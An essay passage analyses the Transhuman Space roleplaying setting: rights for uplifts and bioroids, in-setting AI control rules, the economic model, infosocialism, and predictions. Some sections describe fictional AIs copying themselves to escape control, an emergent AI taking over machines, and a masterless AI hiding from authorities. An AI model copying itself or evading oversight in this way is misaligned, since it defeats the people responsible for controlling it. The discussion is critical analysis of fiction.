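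Uplifted animals have fewer allies. Uplift Rights Now wants the law to recognise four kinds as people, including an octopus called the Astropus. Most members of Sapient Rights Watch sympathise with the idea of special protections but don't think uplifts are ready for full citizenship. That is hard to reconcile with the group's support for full SAI rights, since Joe M'Duro's dog has an IQ only one point below that of RPGnet's SAI-7. Some people accuse Uplift Rights Now of kidnapping uplifts and shipping them to the European Union. Its spokesmen say it wouldn't, because the Europeans are oppressive too.

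### Europe and the other powers

The European Union banned the manufacture of bioroids about a decade before 2100, but Germany and other members give refugee status to bioroids who have escaped exploitation elsewhere. These details come from Jürgen Hubert's story about a murder in Munich, which Steve Jackson Games published in its official collection of invented news for the last quarter of 2100. GURPS Wiki reproduces the story on its *Teralogos News (series)* page.

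In the story, someone has cut the throat of Friedrich Knodt, vice president of the German chapter of the Preservationist League, which has called for all bioroid refugees to be institutionalised. Police find hairs with DNA fragments common to bioroids, and a trace of synthetic pheromones that points to a model built for sex. They have no official theory about the motive. Markus Lange, the League's German president, says he wouldn't be surprised if the killer were a refugee. He calls bioroids living machines whose thoughts aren't their own, and argues that socialisation cannot erase their conditioning.

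Silvie Graf, who speaks for a group that runs halfway houses for bioroids, wonders what Knodt was doing with a pleasure bioroid. She points out that people have blackmailed bioroid citizens for sex and attacked them. The story ends with the case unsolved. Steve Jackson Games describes a similar item in the collection for spring 2101, about a murder whose investigators face accusations of biochauvinism.

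Lange and Stoddard are both troubled that manufacturers train bioroids to serve, but Lange treats the training as a reason to lock bioroids up, while Stoddard sees it as a wrong done to them. European law is closer to Stoddard's view. It forbids making bioroids but protects those who already exist, and American law could treat xoxes the same way. An American could object that a bioroid needs a factory and a year of training, whereas anyone with enough computers can run a thousand xoxes. That might justify a harsher penalty for whoever makes xoxes, but it's harder to see how it justifies deleting them.

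Other governments have different rules. According to Masters, ghosts are citizens in most places, and some SAIs are citizens too. Tropedia notes that the Islamic Caliphate bans ghosts. In the part of Africa where Joe M'Duro lives, SAIs are not citizens. Masters gives the dog's AI, Gellert, a 10-point handicap because it has to keep its existence secret.

On Earth, the authorities fear that xoxes could lead to a nonhuman population explosion. Pulver thought this fear would fade in the outer solar system, which has plenty of room and too few humans to do the work. He also considered including a group in Earth orbit whose "amateur radio astronomy" dishes secretly beam xoxes, dissidents and criminals to receivers in the asteroid belt. He dropped the idea as far-fetched, partly because too few people would need the service.

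### How AIs are controlled

Most societies in the setting fear an AI takeover. Stoddard explains that they therefore require AIs to be programmed to obey the law and not to copy themselves. This requirement is separate from the Reprogrammable trait, which represents obedience to a master. For example, a properly built SAI should refuse if its owner tells it to forge an invoice.

It's less clear what the rule requires of an AI like Gellert, which has no master and which Masters says shouldn't be running around loose. A strictly law-abiding AI might have to turn itself in. Masters instead lets Gellert hide and help look for its owner's killers, so its programming must leave some room for judgement. The rule also makes it hard to know whether SAIs accept their position, because an SAI that opposes AI slavery can't break the law to protest against it, as humans in the Pansapient Action League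 can.

The ban on copying AIs also helps people detect dangerous ones. Masters explains that copying an NAI or LAI is normally just a copyright problem, since such programs won't demand votes or try to conquer the world. But a compliant AI should have solid copy protection and no wish to get around it, so if it copies itself, people take this as the first sign that it has become emergent and turned against them. In the setting's horror stories, an emergent AI spreads into many machines and turns everything around its victims into a weapon. An extra copy is probably easier to detect than a change of motive, so the ban provides a useful warning, although many of the copies detected must be ordinary piracy.

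Shadows worry people more than other AIs do. The law mostly treats them as AIs, but they imitate human personalities, including the human potential for crime, and nobody has programmed them to be honest. Masters says people are alarmed when a shadow copies itself or lets someone else copy it, and some have implants that monitor the news and alert them when this happens.

Xoxhunters track down and delete unauthorised copies, and Stoddard mentions that they are the heroes of popular drama series. Ghosts must be their hardest cases, because Monday's Tanith and Tuesday's Tanith may each honestly believe that she woke first. A xoxhunter would need a trustworthy record of when each copy started, and anyone who could alter that record could trick the hunter into deleting the citizen instead of the xox.

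## How rigorous the speculation is

In a one-line verdict on RPGnet, the reviewer Mark Galeotti called Transhuman Space the best hard science fiction setting yet and praised its understanding of the technological, social and political trends behind its future. Many admirers value the setting for this rigour, which can mean that the machines obey known physics, that the authors worked out what would follow from their assumptions, or that their predictions come true. Transhuman Space does well by some of these standards and badly by others.

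Transhuman Space's prizes reward good games, so they are little help in judging how rigorous its speculation is. According to Steve Jackson Games' *More Award Fun, This Time In French* (2003), the crew of a French website, the Guide du Rôliste Galactique, give the Grog d'Or to the best roleplaying game, line or setting of the year. Transhuman Space won it for 2002 over eleven other nominees, including *Godlike*, *Spycraft* and *Warhammer*. The line was also nominated for an Origins Award that year, but Steve Jackson Games lists the nomination for an adventure, *Orbital Decay*, not the core book.

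### Physics

Horvath (2022) reviewed the game for his site Vintage RPG in *Transhuman Space (2002)*. He doubted much of the setting's history but found its space travel rooted in pretty hard science. He thought the steady colonisation of the solar system was believable, given fusion power and nanotechnology, and compared it to the series *The Expanse*.

The writers also kept up with planetary science. Steve Jackson Games' *Links* page for the setting lists a *Pyramid* article on possible ice at Mercury's poles, and adds that MESSENGER probe photographs confirmed the ice in October 2014. Astronomers already suspected it from radar observations, so the article was more a reflection of good evidence than a prediction.

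Pulver began *Deep Beyond* with the scenery he wanted to use, the outer system's volcanoes, buried oceans and ice geysers, and then looked for reasons why it might pay to send people there. This is a poor way to forecast, because someone who wants a reason will usually find one. But he did reject ideas that didn't make economic sense. One was Fafnir, a sect whose members turn themselves into enormous dragon-shaped spacecraft. The setting's technology allows this, since a mind that can run on any machine could run a spacecraft, but Pulver couldn't work out how they would pay for the ships. He also left out the traditional asteroid belt full of hardy miners. Apart from the helium-3 operation, the outer system's profitable activities make up only a tiny fraction of the economy of 2100.

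The game's rules sometimes expose mistakes. When Masters converted the wingbot to the Fourth Edition, he noticed that the text described it as running on batteries, while its listed traits included a need for air. He decided it must have a fuel cell that takes oxygen from the atmosphere. He also found that the 45-pound wingbot could take less damage than a 5-pound flying machine, so he made the wingbot tougher.

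The terraforming of Mars is harder to defend. Stoddard wrote in Black Gate that its wild success was never easy to believe. Warming a planet or thickening its air is physically possible, but it is hard to see how so much of it could be done before 2100 by a project that began illegally and whose founders had to flee.

### Zeigler's model of the economy

Most of the setting's Earth is based on a spreadsheet. Zeigler wanted consistent figures for each country's population and wealth, so he began with United Nations population projections. The regional figures stopped at 2050, so he extended each region's growth to 2100 with a simple formula. The total came to about 11 billion, very close to the UN's own middle projection at the time. His figure has held up well, as the UN projected about 10.2 billion in 2024.

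For incomes he used the GURPS scale of technology levels, on which the United States of 1999 was a mature level 7 economy with about $30,000 per person. The leading nations of 2100 would be at level 9. After talking to Pulver and Punch, he assumed that each level multiplies productivity by 2.5:

$30,000 × 2.5 × 2.5 = $187,500

That is about 1.85% growth a year for a century, which he considered well within reason given historical trends. But this check is loose. A multiplier of 2 would have given $120,000 and 1.4% growth, and a multiplier of 3 would have given $270,000 and 2.2% growth. Those rates look reasonable too, so we can't tell from history which of these incomes to expect.

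Zeigler then took each country's 1999 output from the *CIA World Factbook* and gave it a growth rate between about 1.5% and 5%. He gave low rates to countries that were already rich or seemed unlikely to fix their economies, and high rates to developing countries that looked stable and could benefit from biotechnology. He admits that the rates were somewhat arbitrary, based on his impressions of each place or on "the demands of dramatic convenience".

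Small differences in these rates have large effects over a century. An economy growing at 1.5% a year becomes about 4.4 times as large, while one growing at 5% becomes about 131 times as large. Zeigler had already decided where he wanted China, Europe and America to end up, and he says it took minimal tweaking to put them there. So the spreadsheet isn't evidence that China will have the largest economy in 2100. India's position is more interesting because it surprised him. India has since overtaken China as the most populous country.

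The model mainly served to keep a team of writers consistent, but it leaves out the setting's strangest feature, that people can buy minds. In RPGnet's price list, an SAI-7 with nearly average human intelligence costs $50,000 and a humanlike body for it costs $145,000. If those dollars are comparable to Zeigler's, a buyer can get a worker who never sleeps and owns nothing for about as much as a leading economy produces per person in a year.

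Employers should want as many of these workers as factories can build, and each new one could help build more. It is hard to see why such an economy would keep growing at the rate of one whose workers take twenty years to raise, and this seems the biggest gap in the setting's logic. Zeigler could reply that growth stayed fairly steady through electrification and the arrival of computers, but those inventions mostly made human workers more productive, whereas an SAI can replace one. Energy, raw materials, unions and laws could all slow growth, but the spreadsheet doesn't include them.

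### Infosocialism

Zeigler was better at extrapolating a political argument. Pulver had mentioned an ideology called "nanosocialism" without developing it, so Zeigler looked for a historical analogy. He reckoned that 2100 fell at a point in the cycle of generations much like the early 1930s, with a crisis approaching. That suggested a counterpart to the Soviet Union, with its own counterpart to Marxism, which he developed from his reading about seed patents, AIDS drugs and Microsoft.

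He then asked how each side would behave. Corporations would use law and technology to stop people copying what they owned. Rebels would respond with data piracy, gene-hacking and reverse engineering, and a revolutionary state would eventually seize the information for itself. Each step gives somebody an understandable reason to take the next. An infosocialist government might also have trouble with SAIs, since a policy of seizing and distributing source code would treat them as public property instead of private property.

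The map was more improvised. In Pulver's earlier fiction, the Transpacific Socialist Alliance had leaders with Chinese names, which became hard to justify once the team took Taiwan out of the Alliance. Zeigler suggested Southeast Asia instead, partly because its ethnic Chinese minorities would explain the names, and added Andean countries to justify the word "Transpacific". He thought the Islamic Caliphate was probably the least plausible of the new powers, but it gave the Arab world a history that didn't simply project current politics forward.

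By June 2002 Zeigler could point to new evidence for his critique. Lawsuits had destroyed the file-sharing service Napster, American copyright law was being used against security researchers as well as hackers, and developing countries were turning to open-source software. A closer parallel came in October 2020, when India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents on Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. No country has become infosocialist, but the dispute Zeigler expected is real. Stoddard thinks the ideology extrapolates only a little from how many librarians and academics already view scientific publishing. He also praises the way the setting's conflicts grow out of its own logic, and considers this an achievement worth emulating.

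Zeigler was prouder of infosocialism than of anything else in the game. He was pleased that some fans sympathised with the Alliance and others with the capitalist powers.

### Optimism and politics

Cascio judged the setting as a professional who had designed future scenarios since the mid-1990s to help charities, corporations and governments plan. In his designer's notes for *Broken Dreams*, he called Transhuman Space far more optimistic than many futurists would be about the next hundred years. Its climate is bad but not devastated, and terrorists have more dangerous technology but haven't carried out any significant attacks. Its intelligent machines mostly enhance people's abilities instead of replacing people completely, which Zeigler's steady growth also seems to require.

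In his summary on RPGnet, Lev Lafayette also called the setting optimistic, "almost to the point of being improbable", though he admired its scope and detail. Horvath found the optimism naive and thought Christopher Shy's dark, unpleasant artwork undercut it.

A more political criticism is that the setting assumes Francis Fukuyama was right in *The End of History?* (1989) that liberal democracy had no serious ideological rival left. Transhuman Space never presents this as its own view, but countries that were rich in 2000 are still rich in 2100, most poor ones are developing in the same way, and the bloc that rejects intellectual property is a convenient villain. On this reading, the game is cyberpunk, a genre about ruthless corporations and the people they crush, told from the corporations' side.

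Zeigler's model lends this some support because it ties income to a single scale of technology, on which a society can only be ahead or behind. The libertarian parts of the setting also fit. In his 2002 review, Stoddard told fellow libertarians that they could enjoy its vision of space as a new source of freedom, and he mentioned a suggested campaign theme, "Adam Smith on Mars".

But infosocialism is a serious ideological rival, and Zeigler built it from complaints he took seriously. The rich countries also disagree about who has rights at all, a question basic to liberalism. America gives ghosts citizenship and treats SAIs roughly as farm animals, while Europe bans the manufacture of bioroids. Even if history has ended in 2100 for those the law already counts as people, it hasn't for everyone else, so the criticism works better against the setting's economics than against its treatment of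 artificial minds.

Players had a more practical complaint, which was that they couldn't see what to do in such a world. Masters replied in *Changing Times* with a catalogue of possibilities, from the ocean depths to the Kuiper Belt, and from deadly espionage to "weird sitcoms". That is a fair answer, but Stoddard's experience shows that it left the game master with a lot of work. Stoddard thought about the setting for a couple of years before he ran anything in it. His first two campaigns both used problems already developed in the setting. The first followed private detectives who investigated sabotaged software and "whitemail", threats to expose influential people unless they support a political cause. The second was cosmic horror, in which nearly all the inhuman threats came from human technology.

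### Predictions that have come due

The setting's early history has mostly failed as a forecast. Stoddard lists several of the misses in Black Gate, and Horvath mentions the pandemic.

| Event in the setting | Date in the setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic | 2015 | Covid-19 became a pandemic in 2020 |
| China and Taiwan reunite peacefully | By 2022 | They remain separate |
| North and South Korea reunite peacefully | By 2025 | They remain separate |
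| China lands on Mars | 2026 | A Chinese rover landed in 2021, but no people have |
| Britain is still in the European Union | 2100 | Britain left in 2020 |

The pandemic was only five years early, a respectable guess. Horvath also cites the repaired ozone layer, cured diseases and disarmed nuclear weapons as signs of naivety. He is probably wrong about the ozone. A UN-backed scientific assessment published in January 2023 projected that the layer would recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

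Some details now seem comically dated. Cascio wrote a guide to the web service providers of January 2100, which the publisher cut from *Broken Dreams* for lack of space. The popular choice, WOW!, costs $30 a month and includes ten free hours in virtual worlds. Its main rival offers fifteen hours, but some customers occasionally lose their connection for a few minutes. People in the setting can copy their minds into computers, but they shop for internet access much as Americans did in 2003. SF Encyclopedia calls the setting very much a "future of its time" and traces it to trends such as European unification, hacker culture and anarcho-capitalism.

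Stoddard suggests that game masters could leave the early twenty-first century vague. That would work for most of these failures, because whether a ghost is a person doesn't depend on whether Korea is united, but it wouldn't work for the assumption that AI stays near the human level.

### Why there is no singularity

The premise that a truly superior AI is too hard to build is convenient for a roleplaying game, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: >H games*, a mailing-list message written before the game came out, described how difficult it is to play minds better than one's own. A game master can fake a brilliant villain by pretending that the villain foresaw the players' every move three months earlier. Brilliant player characters are harder to fake, and Yudkowsky suggested secretly changing the story so that whatever the players deduced turned out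 to be true. Keeping AIs close to human ability avoids these tricks and lets a human and an AI share an adventure on fairly equal terms.

RPGnet's price list makes it harder to believe. Each extra point of IQ doubles the price of an SAI, and one with an IQ of 12 costs $400,000. If the pattern continued, an IQ of 20, far beyond ordinary genius in GURPS, would cost about $102 million. A government that can mine Saturn could easily afford that, so money can't be the obstacle. Either the necessary computers don't exist or nobody knows how to write the program.

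Players in an EN World forum thread disagreed about how rigorous the speculation is. DarkKestral thought AIs would be cheaper to train than humans and could easily improve their own intelligence. Prosfilaes saw no reason why a computer should be better than a human at improving its own intelligence, and doubted that adding processors would help for long. He also argued that a simulated brain might need so much power that employers would do better to hire a human.

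The setting depends on prosfilaes being right about self-improvement but wrong about cost, since its AIs are common in daily life. Both could be true, but an SAI doesn't have to be a better scientist than a human to speed up AI research. A laboratory could buy ten thousand that were only as good, and they would think faster and work all night. The setting's laws against AIs copying themselves don't stop their owners from buying more, so the premise holds only if research is too difficult for even a huge increase in researchers to make much difference. That is possible, but it is a much stronger assumption than that superior AI is hard to build.

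*Eclipse Phase*, a roleplaying game from 2009, makes the opposite choice. Rogue AIs have fought a war against humanity, forcibly uploaded millions of people and left Earth a wasteland. The survivors face possible extinction, whereas people in *Transhuman Space* have time to take an AI's case to court. SF Encyclopedia's entry on *Eclipse Phase* notes that both games draw on modern hard science fiction, but doesn't say that one influenced the other.

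Real AI in late 2026 doesn't fit the setting's scale very well. GURPS gives a mind a single IQ score that supports all its mental skills, so an SAI is a little better or worse than a person at all mental tasks. Today's systems outperform experts at some very difficult intellectual work and fail at jobs that a competent office worker could do. They also carry out a growing share of AI research, which is how one would expect a singularity to start. Events haven't refuted the setting's premise that no singularity occurs, but it looks less likely to hold than it did in 2002.

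The assumption that programmers can make an AI obey the law looks weaker still. Today's developers train a model on examples and feedback until it usually behaves as they want, rather than programming it with rules it can't break, and it still sometimes misbehaves. If SAIs were like this, a manufacturer couldn't truthfully advertise one as "honest by design". Courts would also have to decide whom to blame when an SAI committed a crime that neither its owner nor its maker wanted.

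Real law has started by denying AI personhood. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes against recognising AI as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that an AI can't be the inventor on an American patent, because "individual" in the Patent Act means a human. The judges said they didn't need to consider what rights AI systems might have. The fictional justices in *Sanchez* reasoned similarly, reading "person" to exclude LOGOS whether or not it was sapient. The real case was much narrower, since Stephen Thaler was seeking patents for inventions he credited to his system, not the system's freedom.
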